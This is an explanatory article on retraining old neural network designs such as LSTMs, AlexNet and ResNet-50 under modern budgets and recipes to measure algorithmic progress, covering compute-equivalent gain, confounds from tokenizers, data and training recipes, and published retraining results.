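# Retraining historical neural architectures with modern training budgets and recipes

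## What retraining an old design measures

Retraining a historical neural architecture means rebuilding an old design, such as a recurrent network from the mid-2010s or the first transformer of 2017, and training it today with a known amount of computation. Researchers do this to measure progress in algorithms. Language models and image classifiers have improved enormously since 2012, but developers also used far more computing power to train them, so researchers cannot tell from the improvement alone how much came from better methods. By retraining an old design, they can measure how much less computation today's method needs to reach the same result.

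A method here consists of an architecture and a training recipe. The architecture is the network's layers, their connections and the operations they perform. The training recipe is everything else that determines how the network learns, including the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network after each batch of examples), the learning rate, the regularization, and the split of the budget between a larger model and more data.

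### Compute, loss and the compute-equivalent gain

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that a training run uses. For a language model, the usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs.

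The result is usually a loss, measured on text kept out of training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 3, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3, or about 20, equally likely tokens. Researchers call this number of tokens the perplexity.

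As compute grows, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can go below on a given dataset because the text itself is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve above E. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the gap above E shrinks as compute grows. With α = 0.1, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the gap. This short form assumes that model size and data are well balanced at every budget. It follows from a longer form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to transformers in 2022, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where the second term reflects the limited size of the model and the third reflects the limited data. When the longer form is minimized with compute, 6ND, held fixed, both terms fall with compute at the same exponent, ab/(a + b). The resulting curve of best losses is the compute-optimal frontier.

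The gap between two such curves, one for the old method and one for the new, can be measured as a ratio of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this ratio the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. The paper applies it to improvements that developers add after training, such as access to a calculator, but the same procedure works for comparing old and new methods. If the improved system is trained with compute C, and the unimproved system would need an estimated compute C′ to perform as well, the CEG is C′/C. Both systems have to make the best use of their compute, otherwise the ratio partly measures waste.

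In an invented example, compute is measured in units of 10^18 FLOPs. Both methods have a floor of E = 2 and an exponent of α = 0.1, with A = 2.0 for the old method and A = 1.7 for the new one. With one unit of compute, the old method reaches a loss of 4.0 and the new one 3.7. For the old method to reach 3.7, 2.0·C^(−0.1) has to fall to 1.7, which takes (2.0/1.7)^10, or about 5.1 units, so the CEG is about 5.

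Such small exponents make the CEG sensitive to small changes in loss. If a better learning rate lowered the old method's A from 2.0 to 1.9, its loss at one unit would improve by only 0.1, but the CEG would drop from 5.1 to 3.0.

In the example the exponents are equal, so the CEG is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every budget. If the exponents differ, as they seem to between LSTMs and transformers, the CEG changes with compute and means little without its reference compute, the budget at which the researcher calculates it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the CEG as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget instead of the old one's.

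### How an LSTM and a transformer process text

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a leading architecture for language before 2017. It is a recurrent network, so it reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. This summary is stored in the cell state, a list of numbers controlled by three gates. At each token, the forget gate scales down the old contents, the input gate sets how much new content to add, and the output gate sets how much of the cell to pass on as the hidden state. The gates depend on the hidden state from the previous token. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer can look up the numerical codes of all the words in a passage at once, but must compute the hidden states in order because each depends on the one before. *xLSTM* (2024), which proposes a modified LSTM, lists this sequential computation among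 the architecture's three main limitations.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, has no such chain. Its central operation is self-attention. Each position in the text produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers; the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the model repeats the pair of operations over many layers. Since nothing in this tells the network about word order, the designers add a code for each position to the input. In a language model a mask blocks every position from the tokens after it. During training the whole text is already available, so the model can work out its predictions for all positions at once, each from its own permitted past. (When it generates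 new text it still has to go token by token.)

According to Vaswani and colleagues, a recurrent layer needs on the order of n sequential steps to process a passage of n tokens, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number. However, self-attention compares all pairs of positions, so its computation grows with n². A FLOP count doesn't include time spent waiting for earlier steps to finish, so an LSTM and a transformer may use the same training compute and still need very different numbers of hours on the same chips. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measured in FLOPs therefore leaves out that part of the transformer's advantage.

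### Trends fitted to published models

The best-known estimate of progress in language models involved almost no training of new models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test sets, two from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank, and kept about 231 models whose size, training data, date and perplexity they knew. They then fitted the longer scaling law with the added assumption that the effective size of a model and of its dataset grows exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than a model from 2015 with the same number of parameters. After comparing about 90 variants of the equation, they concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

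If that pace held throughout, the total gain would be about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues give this figure for 2014 to 2023, though later works often quote it for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset. They call it a naive extrapolation and note that their data contain no gain as large as 10,000×. Compounding also greatly widens the uncertainty. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of roughly 340×, and one of 4.5 months would give roughly 100 million×.

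An estimate of this kind is a residual, the improvement that remains after accounting for the fitted effects of model size and data, so it is only as good as that fit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it with the Solow residual in economics, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers tended to introduce new algorithms and larger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They also note that the equation cannot separate better use of data from better data, and that papers differed in how they split text into tokens and ran evaluations.

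The method is even weaker for a single innovation. Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, using 103 transformers and 127 other models, and obtained a CEG of 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They consider experiments the better tool for studying specific innovations.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection. In the fitted equation, every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and a laboratory chooses how much compute and data to use after it has seen, in smaller trials, how good its algorithms are. Whitfill simplifies the law to dataset size alone and writes it in logarithms:

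ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

Here Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year, and ε the hidden advantage of one laboratory over others in the same year. The rate of progress is the ratio β_year/β. Researchers fitting the equation cannot observe ε, so they omit it. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes their advantage to data, which makes β too high and the estimate of progress too low. If better algorithms let a laboratory use less data, β is too low and the estimate of progress too high. Whitfill considers both cases plausible. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden advantage and dataset size produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%.

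Whitfill has one clue to the size of the bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Because β is the denominator of the rate, the published rate would be about nine times too high if 0.37 is correct. In a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted that growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated and called the objection potentially devastating.

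The factor of nine is less reliable than the objection behind it. It applies to the annual growth rate, so dividing that rate by nine would shrink 22,000× to about 3× over the whole period. Whitfill calls it a first-pass figure and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already offered one, which is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. The remaining objection is that the published data are not enough to determine the size of the bias, or even its direction.

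Later observational work has the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) replaces loss with a capability score built from many benchmarks. Its estimates of algorithmic progress include 3.5× and 2.7× a year, the second with an interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. The results depend partly on how one estimates the benefit of extra compute. Larger models also tend to have better algorithms, so comparing all models, instead of comparing within families that share a training recipe, makes compute look more valuable and algorithmic progress look slower, as in Whitfill's first case.

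### What an experiment can settle

Retraining lets the experimenter assign compute budgets instead of relying on the ones laboratories chose. A method therefore cannot receive more compute because it is better, which is why Whitfill recommends experiments. The experimenter also decides what stays the same. Two models can share their training text, tokenizer and test set and differ only in architecture, or they can differ in only one component.

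The idea predates its use on language models. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider used decades-old computers to compare programs for logical satisfiability problems. Modern programs on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s did on hardware from 2019, so by this comparison software and hardware contributed about equally.

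Retraining old designs can separate causes that change together in published results, as a recent experiment shows. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one openly published model design (architecture and training recipe) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOPs. All runs used the same tokenizer and context length. Because losses on different text collections are not comparable, Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of better data improved results as much as a 12× increase in compute, and six years of better model designs as much as a 3.7× increase. An observational fit on perplexity would have combined the two effects.

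Changing data and design together produced a gain of 1.57× a year, roughly half the 3× a year in the observational estimate that Patel and Han cite from Ho and colleagues. The two figures may still be compatible, because the experiment was small and used benchmarks instead of perplexity, and Patel and Han expect some improvements to matter more in larger models or longer texts. But 1.57× a year compounds to about 15× over six years, far more than the 3× that a literal reading of Whitfill's factor would leave for a whole decade.

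A retraining experiment measures the gap between two specified methods, and the result depends on the data and budgets used. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary their data, so their figures leave out any contribution from better text. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so any figure they give for a large modern budget is an extrapolation. They also concede that someone might find settings that make the old designs look better.

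Retraining an old design does not show what researchers would have achieved with it at the time. A rebuilt LSTM benefits from large web collections, present-day hardware and years of accumulated knowledge about how to set a learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to keep it from memorizing a small dataset, because there was little risk of that with plentiful web text. The change materially improved the LSTM's loss. A team in 2016 with a small corpus would have had good reason to leave dropout on. Its token-by-token training would also have taken longer on the slower chips of the time, whatever the FLOP count. Some later inventions are useful because they keep very large training runs from breaking down. Patel and Han consider this, more than any saving of compute, the main contribution of model research in these years, but a comparison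 does not measure it at a budget where both designs train without trouble.

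## Deciding what to restore and what to modernize

Anyone retraining "the LSTM" first has to decide which version to use. *xLSTM* trained a plain stack of LSTM layers on 15 billion tokens of text and got a perplexity of about 2,418, far too high for a usable language model. Perplexity fell to 35.5, with about 100 million fewer parameters, when the LSTM layers were put into a residual backbone, where each layer processes a normalized copy of its input and the network adds the original input to the result.

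Both networks are LSTMs, and the first figure probably reflects failed training more than any limit of LSTM layers. Residual connections are also old enough to include in an LSTM of the period, since *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes LSTM language models that already had them.

### Four experiments

A full restoration keeps the old architecture and the complete old recipe, and adds only compute. It tests how well the method, as people practised it, would have worked with a larger budget. Following the old recipe exactly is hard because it contains numbers chosen for one length of training. The original recipe for ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, ran for 90 passes over the data and divided the learning rate by ten every 30 passes. In a run of 600 passes, the same rule would reduce the learning rate to almost nothing long before the end. Stretching the intervals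 avoids this but changes the recipe.

Training an old architecture with a modern recipe tests what the architecture itself can do. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) did this for ResNet-50, improving only its training.

The other two experiments start from a current model. A single reversion puts back one old component, such as the original way of encoding word order, to measure how much worse the model does without the newer one. A joint reversion puts back all the old components at once to measure the combined effect of the newer ones. Gundlach and colleagues' retro transformer is a joint reversion of four components. It keeps the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it is not a full restoration of the 2017 transformer.

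### Separating architecture from recipe

Suppose an experimenter trains an old and a new architecture, each with both an old and a new recipe, and records how much compute each combination needs to reach the same loss. These invented figures are in units of 10^18 FLOPs.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 60 | 20 |
| New architecture | 30 | 4 |

Going from the old method to the new one cuts compute by a factor of 60/4, or 15. The new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 60/30, or 2×, with the old recipe and 20/4, or 5×, with the new recipe. Both figures are correct, but on a logarithmic scale the architecture accounts for 26% of the total gain when measured with the old recipe and 59% when measured with the new one.

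The two figures differ because the new architecture benefits more from the new recipe than the old architecture does. This interaction is a factor of 5/2, or 2.5. The recipe's gain on the old architecture is 60/20, or 3×, so the total gain is 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15×. If the interaction factor were 1, the total would be the product of the two separate gains.

Restoring one old component at a time can therefore give misleading estimates. Starting from the new method, restoring only the architecture loses a factor of 5, and restoring only the recipe loses a factor of 7.5. Multiplying these suggests a gain of 37.5×, which counts the interaction between architecture and recipe twice. Upgrading each part of the old method separately and multiplying the gains suggests 6×, because this leaves out the interaction. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the results of restoring single components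 overstated the joint gain. They compare restoring one component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

A report on such an experiment should give all four cells, the architecture's gain under each recipe, and the interaction factor. The geometric mean of the two architecture gains is 3.2×, but it doesn't show how much the gains differ between recipes. The interaction factor needs more repeated runs than the other figures because it combines the errors of four cells. If each cell is independently uncertain by 10%, the factor is uncertain by about 20%.

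Neither column of the table is automatically the fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues treat accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and measurement noise, which includes the luck of picking the best of many runs. Ideally, each architecture would be trained with its own best recipe, because a shared one can favour one architecture over another. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a small image transformer with each of two recipes, the recipe determined which model scored higher on the main test set. To support a claim about what an architecture can do, the experimenter should tune a recipe for each architecture and compare the best results.

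It is useful to separate improvements due to the architecture from those due to the training recipe, because the recipe's gains may not carry over to other tasks. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) argues that training methods can be more task-specific than architectures.

When a full grid would take too much compute, running part of one still helps. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposed architectures and recipes together, and the researchers checked which had produced the gains. Tuning only the recipe of the first proposed architecture helped on all six tasks, but searching over architectures helped far more on five. The researchers also retrained the new architectures with the fixed recipe of an earlier search method, and they still beat that method on four tasks. On a fifth task, the new architecture's own recipe used 1,000 training passes and the earlier recipe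 used 200, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Tokenizer

The tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Older language models often used whole words as tokens, and one standard benchmark had a vocabulary of 793,471 words. Restoring the old tokenizer tests the complete old system, including how it handles rare words. To compare only the networks, researchers can give both designs a modern tokenizer.

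Loss per token is not comparable across tokenizers, because they cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 3.2, while another cuts them into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 3.8. The first model looks better, but its total loss is 800 and the second model's is 760. The usual correction, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is:

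bits per byte = (T/B) × L/ln 2

T is the number of tokens, B the number of bytes in the same text, and L the loss per token. The two models have losses of 1.15 and 1.10 bits per byte, so the second is better.

Papers disagree on how far this correction goes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte and perplexity per word or per byte as measures that do not depend on the tokenizer. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) argues that the tokenizer is part of the model, and that comparisons per word or per character are valid only between models that use the same tokenizer.

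Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, support the second view with a simple test. They consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, these models' bits per byte varies with vocabulary size and is lowest at around 24,000 tokens. Common tokenizers build their vocabularies from data and turn frequent strings into single tokens, so common text gets a higher probability before any training. The test shows that bits per byte is not a neutral measure, but it doesn't show how much of this initial advantage remains after training.

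For a question about architecture, the simplest solution is to use one tokenizer for both designs. If the old tokenizer is part of the system under test, bits per byte is still a fair measure, but only of which combination of tokenizer and network encodes the text in fewer bits. Converting to bits per byte makes a model look better than it is if its vocabulary replaces rare words with a single "unknown" marker, because the model never has to predict which rare word appeared.

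### Training text and context length

Restoring the old training text tests a design with the data its developers had, while a modern corpus tests it with plentiful and more varied text. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, even in bits per byte, because each corpus has its own irreducible loss. All the models need the same test text, which still favors the model trained on the most similar text. A mixed test set reduces this problem. The one in *Byte Language Models* has 18,523 documents from sources that include web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit and computer code.

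Old corpora can also limit which abilities a network can show. The One Billion Word benchmark, with about 829 million words of news, consists of shuffled sentences, so a model trained on it gains nothing from looking beyond the current sentence. Restoring this corpus therefore wastes much of a transformer's ability to use distant text, even if the experimenter sets a long context length.

Context length is the number of tokens a model can use at once. Restoring a short context tests the network under its original conditions, while a longer one tests whether it can use distant text. Losses at different context lengths are not comparable, because more preceding text usually makes prediction easier. In separate windows of 128 tokens, a token has about 64 others before it on average, compared with about 1,000 in windows of 2,048.

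Besides window length, recurrent networks have a second setting, the number of tokens the training signal travels back through. Gundlach and colleagues used 128-token windows for all their models but cut off the LSTM's training signal after 32 tokens. The LSTM could still carry information further than that, but it could not learn directly from a mistake that depended on a word more than 32 tokens back.

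### Regularization and numerical precision

Many old recipes used strong regularization. Restoring it tests the recipe as published, while removing it, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the LSTM's dropout, tests the network when text is plentiful. If only the old design keeps regularization it no longer needs, the CEG will also reflect the harm that regularization does.

A restored value may also be wrong for the new conditions. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* tuned the dropout rate separately for each of its models on the One Billion Word benchmark, and the chosen rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. A faithful restoration would repeat the tuning instead of copying one of the rates.

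Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Many modern recipes use mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits to save time and memory, but the original ResNet-50 recipe did not. Restoring full precision tests whether the old network depends on accurate arithmetic, while using lower precision tests whether it can train under present-day conditions. FLOP counts are less reliable for comparing computation across these runs because they count 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, even though 16-bit operations are usually faster.

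A default precision setting can also handicap one architecture. *xLSTM* omits three recurrent or related designs from its largest experiments, which had already started when a reasonable setting for those designs was found. A short full-precision run of a small model would help reveal such a problem.

### Parameters and tokens

A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Retraining an old architecture with its original split between model size and data tests the developers' choice of split as well as the architecture. Using a modern split instead shows the architecture closer to its best. If each architecture keeps the split of its own time, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) includes the improvement from the modern split.

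Rules for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens differ considerably. At 10^21 FLOPs, the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 gives about 7.7 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens, in the version Gundlach and colleagues use. The later rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the effect of changing the rule separately, with a formula, instead of training another set of models. Both rules come from experiments on transformers, so the best split for an LSTM could be different.

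The parameter count, N, also needs a definition, because it depends on whether the embedding table is included. This table stores a list of numbers for each of the GPT-2 tokenizer's 50,257 tokens. It takes up almost 13 million of the 29 million parameters in the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so leaving it out would cut N by about 44%. The cut would be far smaller in a large model.

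### Potential and history

Researchers had already trained LSTMs on billions of words by 2017, so a rebuilt LSTM trained on that much text has a historical precedent. *Contextual LSTM (CLSTM) models for Large scale NLP tasks* (2016) describes LSTMs trained on about 1.3 billion words of Google News, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports training a four-layer LSTM on about 100 billion words.

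The 2017 LSTM run took about 5 × 10^18 FLOPs by the usual 6ND approximation, not counting the embedding and output layers. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 20.5 million parameters. At their 40 tokens per parameter, it trained on at most about 820 million tokens and used around 10^17 FLOPs. The 2017 LSTM trained on over a hundred times as much text and used roughly fifty times the compute.

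It was also badly balanced by present standards, with only 8.4 million parameters outside the embedding and output layers. The researchers kept it that small so that, as a baseline, it would use the same compute per word as their own, much larger model. Its perplexity fell from 54.5 after 10 billion words to 47.0 after 100 billion. A much older kind of model, which estimates probabilities by counting five-word sequences, reached 45.3 with somewhat more text.

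The combination of web text, a modern tokenizer, a well-chosen size and a recipe tuned with later knowledge makes a rebuilt LSTM anachronistic. Its result shows the architecture's potential rather than how it performed in its own time.

A historical claim needs a full restoration that uses only components and settings published by a cutoff date. Even then, the experimenter has some hindsight, because they know which of the many ideas available in 2016 turned out well.

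### A specification to complete before training

The experimenter should write down these choices before the first run, because changes to the baseline are easy to justify once the results are known. The example is an invented comparison of an LSTM with a current transformer.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The claim that the result should support | What the LSTM architecture can do with modern training |
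| Experiment | Full restoration, modern recipe, single reversion or joint reversion | Modern recipe, tuned separately for each architecture |
| Cutoff date | The latest date allowed for each part of the old design | End of 2016 for the architecture; none for the recipe |
| Architecture | Layers, residual connections, normalization, and how the network grows | LSTM with residual connections; one, two and four layers |
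| Recipe | Settings shared by both designs, settings tuned for each, and the number of trials | Same optimizer; 20 trials each for learning rate and batch size |
| Tokenizer | Name, vocabulary size and bytes per token | One 32,000-token vocabulary for both |
| Training text | Corpus, version and number of passes | One web corpus, one pass |
| Test | Test text and measure | Shared mixed test set; loss per token |
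| Context | Training window, reach of the training signal, test window | 512 tokens for all three |
| Regularization | Values, and when they change | No dropout; one check at 0.1 |
| Precision | Number format and any exceptions | Mixed precision; one full-precision check per design |
| Parameters and tokens | Ratios to try, and what counts as a parameter | 10, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, embeddings included |
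| Runs | Compute budgets and repeats | Five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs; three repeats |
| Result | The ratio to report and its reference compute | CEG at an LSTM budget of 10^19 FLOPs |

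## What retrained image networks showed

Image classification suits retraining experiments because researchers have used the same benchmark, ImageNet, since 2012. It has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among its five best guesses. Most of the older designs are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image so each filter can detect its pattern anywhere in the image.

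### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

AlexNet is the convolutional network whose ImageNet result in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later designs needed to match it. They trained open-source versions of AlexNet and 14 later networks, largely with the default settings of the software library PyTorch. For each network they counted the epochs, or passes over the training images, that it took to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They then calculated:

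C = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs to reach the target

The operations per image are those of a forward pass, which computes the network's prediction from the image. Training also requires computing how to correct the network, which roughly triples every total but does not change the ratios between totals.

AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image over 90 epochs, or about 8.9 × 10^16 operations in total. EfficientNet-B0 (2019) used 0.39 billion per image over 4 epochs, or about 2.0 × 10^15 in total. With AlexNet's budget as the reference compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 44×, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

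Most of the gain came from faster learning, since EfficientNet-B0 needed about 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but only halved the operations per image. GoogLeNet's earlier gain of 4.3× came entirely from faster learning. The 2014 network needed only 8 epochs but used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet. ShuffleNet v2 reached 25× by cutting operations per image by a factor of 5.5 and epochs by a factor of 4.5.

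Some later networks did poorly on this measure. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 needed only 2.2 times less. A low target undervalues networks built for higher accuracy, such as ResNet-50, which eventually reaches a top-5 accuracy of about 93%. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the target, its efficiency improved by a further 2.1×. They also tried ResNet-50's own accuracy as a higher target, and EfficientNet reached it with about 10 times less compute. This gave a halving time of 17 months, close to the first estimate, but it is only one extra comparison.

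The result depends heavily on details of the training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The learning rate schedule had a larger effect. At first, many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the recipe cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often multiplied the measured efficiency by 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. Because AlexNet kept its original schedule, the comparison may favour the newer networks. Two other choices probably favour AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown gave it better starting weights than the original had, and they did little to tune the newer networks for fast early learning.

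The 44× figure also rests on a run that EfficientNet's developers did, not Hernandez and Brown. The developers supplied the figure of 4 epochs from a run in which they had shortened the warm-up (the initial period of rising learning rate) from five epochs to one. One more epoch would have lowered the gain to about 36×. The best network that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves gave 25×. Their larger estimate, 61× in three years for machine translation, used compute estimates and learning curves from earlier work, with no retraining.

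Progress can also be measured by comparing accuracy at a fixed amount of inference compute. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports that EfficientNet-B1 classifies an image with almost the same number of operations as AlexNet, but reaches 79.1% top-1 accuracy compared with AlexNet's 56.5%. This comparison leaves out the number of training epochs, so it doesn't directly measure training compute. The paper lists AlexNet at 1.42 billion operations per image, nearly twice the figure above, probably because it counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Mixing the two conventions in one comparison would create a false gain or loss of about 2×.

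### A digit network from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it for his blog post *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) and trained it on his laptop in about 90 seconds.

The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, and used the same number of examples as the 1989 paper, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess how some of the layers connected, because those details are missing from the paper. His version misclassified 4.09% of its test images, compared with 5.00% in the original paper.

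He then modernized the network without enlarging it. He first replaced the squared-error loss with the logarithmic loss that language models use, which removed all errors on the training images but raised the test error slightly, to 4.38%. Switching to the AdamW optimizer, now a common choice, lowered the test error to 3.59%. Shifting the training images at random by up to one pixel and making 60 passes over the data instead of 23 lowered it to 2.19%. Adding dropout, using a simpler activation function and making 80 passes lowered it to 1.59%, about 60% fewer errors than at the start.

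Karpathy also trained both versions on 50,000 images, which separates the effect of modern methods from the effect of more data:

| Test error | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 training images | 4.09% | 1.59% |
| 50,000 training images | 2.74% | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the error by 61% on the small dataset and by 54% on the large one. More data cut the error by 33% with the old methods and by 21% with the modern ones. The two gains overlap, probably because randomly shifted images provide some of the same benefit as additional images. The smallest difference in the table, between 1.59% and 1.25%, is about eight test images, so a single run of each version is not enough to show that the difference is real.

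The modern methods almost quadrupled training time, though Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of course notebooks adapted from the post, describes them as leaving the time needed to use the network unchanged. The larger dataset lengthened training even more, from about 168,000 processed images to 5 million with the 1989 methods. Karpathy found that more passes over the small dataset did not help the old version much, so the new images did matter. The experiment does not show how much compute either change would save at a fixed error rate.

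Karpathy also built a tiny vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, with about as many parameters and operations as the old network. It did worse than the convolutional network. He notes that many later inventions, such as residual connections, matter mainly in much larger networks. A reconstruction of this size therefore cannot measure their value.

### New recipes for old ImageNet networks

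Most of Karpathy's changes were to the training recipe. In *FBNetV3*, Dai, Wan and colleagues (2020) found that recipe changes also help much larger networks. They searched automatically for a better recipe for FBNetV2-L3, a recent network. The search covered the optimizer, the learning rate, weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero) and several kinds of regularization. It could also turn on weight averaging, which uses a running average of the parameters as the final network.

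The new recipe raised FBNetV2-L3's top-1 accuracy by 0.8 points, from 79.1% to 79.9%. Older networks gained much more from it, although nobody had tuned it for them:

| Network | Original recipe | New recipe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 62.3% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 81.2% | 3.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 81.9% | 3.6 |

The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. With the new training recipe, ResNet-50 beat the old results of ResNet-152, which uses almost three times as many operations per image. Anyone comparing a new architecture with the published ResNet figures could therefore have credited the architecture with gains that came from a better recipe.

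ResNet-50 led AlexNet by 19.5 points with the original recipes and by 16.9 points with the new one, so most of the progress between those two networks came from architecture. The recipe explains a larger share of the smaller differences between networks from 2015 onwards.

When Dai and colleagues searched only over the optimizer and its settings, without weight averaging, ResNet-50 reached 78.0%. The narrower search also left out options such as dropout, so this result does not isolate the effect of weight averaging. In a direct test on another network, FBNetV3-G, weight averaging raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. But Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) reported in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* that it badly hurt networks with batch normalization, a standard ResNet component that rescales signals using statistics from each batch of images. They therefore left weight averaging out when they modernized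 a ResNet. These conflicting results suggest that the benefit depends on the implementation or on the rest of the recipe.

Dai and colleagues also found that changing the recipe reversed the ranking of a widened ResNet-18 and a deepened one. The wider network led by 0.1 points after 30 epochs, but the deeper one led by 0.5 points after 90. The 0.1-point lead could easily be chance, since Wightman and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points when they trained ResNet-50 with 100 random seeds. But changing only the weight decay also reversed the order, taking the wider network from 0.25 points ahead to 0.36 behind.

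*Revisiting ResNets* improved a ResNet-200 one change at a time. Changes to training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small architectural changes then raised it to 83.4%. The training changes account for about three quarters of the improvement, but this share depends on the order in which the changes were made. The largest gain, 1.5 points, came from lowering the weight decay after adding four kinds of regularization. In a separate test without the added regularization, lowering the weight decay reduced accuracy by 0.8 points.

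### Gains in accuracy and gains in efficiency

These studies showed that better training recipes explained much of the improvement that researchers had credited to newer architectures. But the new recipes often involve longer training, so part of the improvement comes from additional compute. Higher accuracy after a longer run does not by itself show that the method is more efficient.

The recipes of Wightman and colleagues illustrate the difference. All the rows below are for ResNet-50 tested on images of 224 × 224 pixels. The compute figures are estimates relative to the older recipe, assuming that the compute needed for an image is proportional to its number of pixels.

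| Recipe | Epochs | Width of training images | Training compute | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older PyTorch recipe | 90 | 224 pixels | 1.0 | 76.1% |
| Wightman, short | 100 | 160 pixels | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| Wightman, medium | 300 | 224 pixels | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Wightman, long | 600 | 224 pixels | 6.7 | 80.4% |

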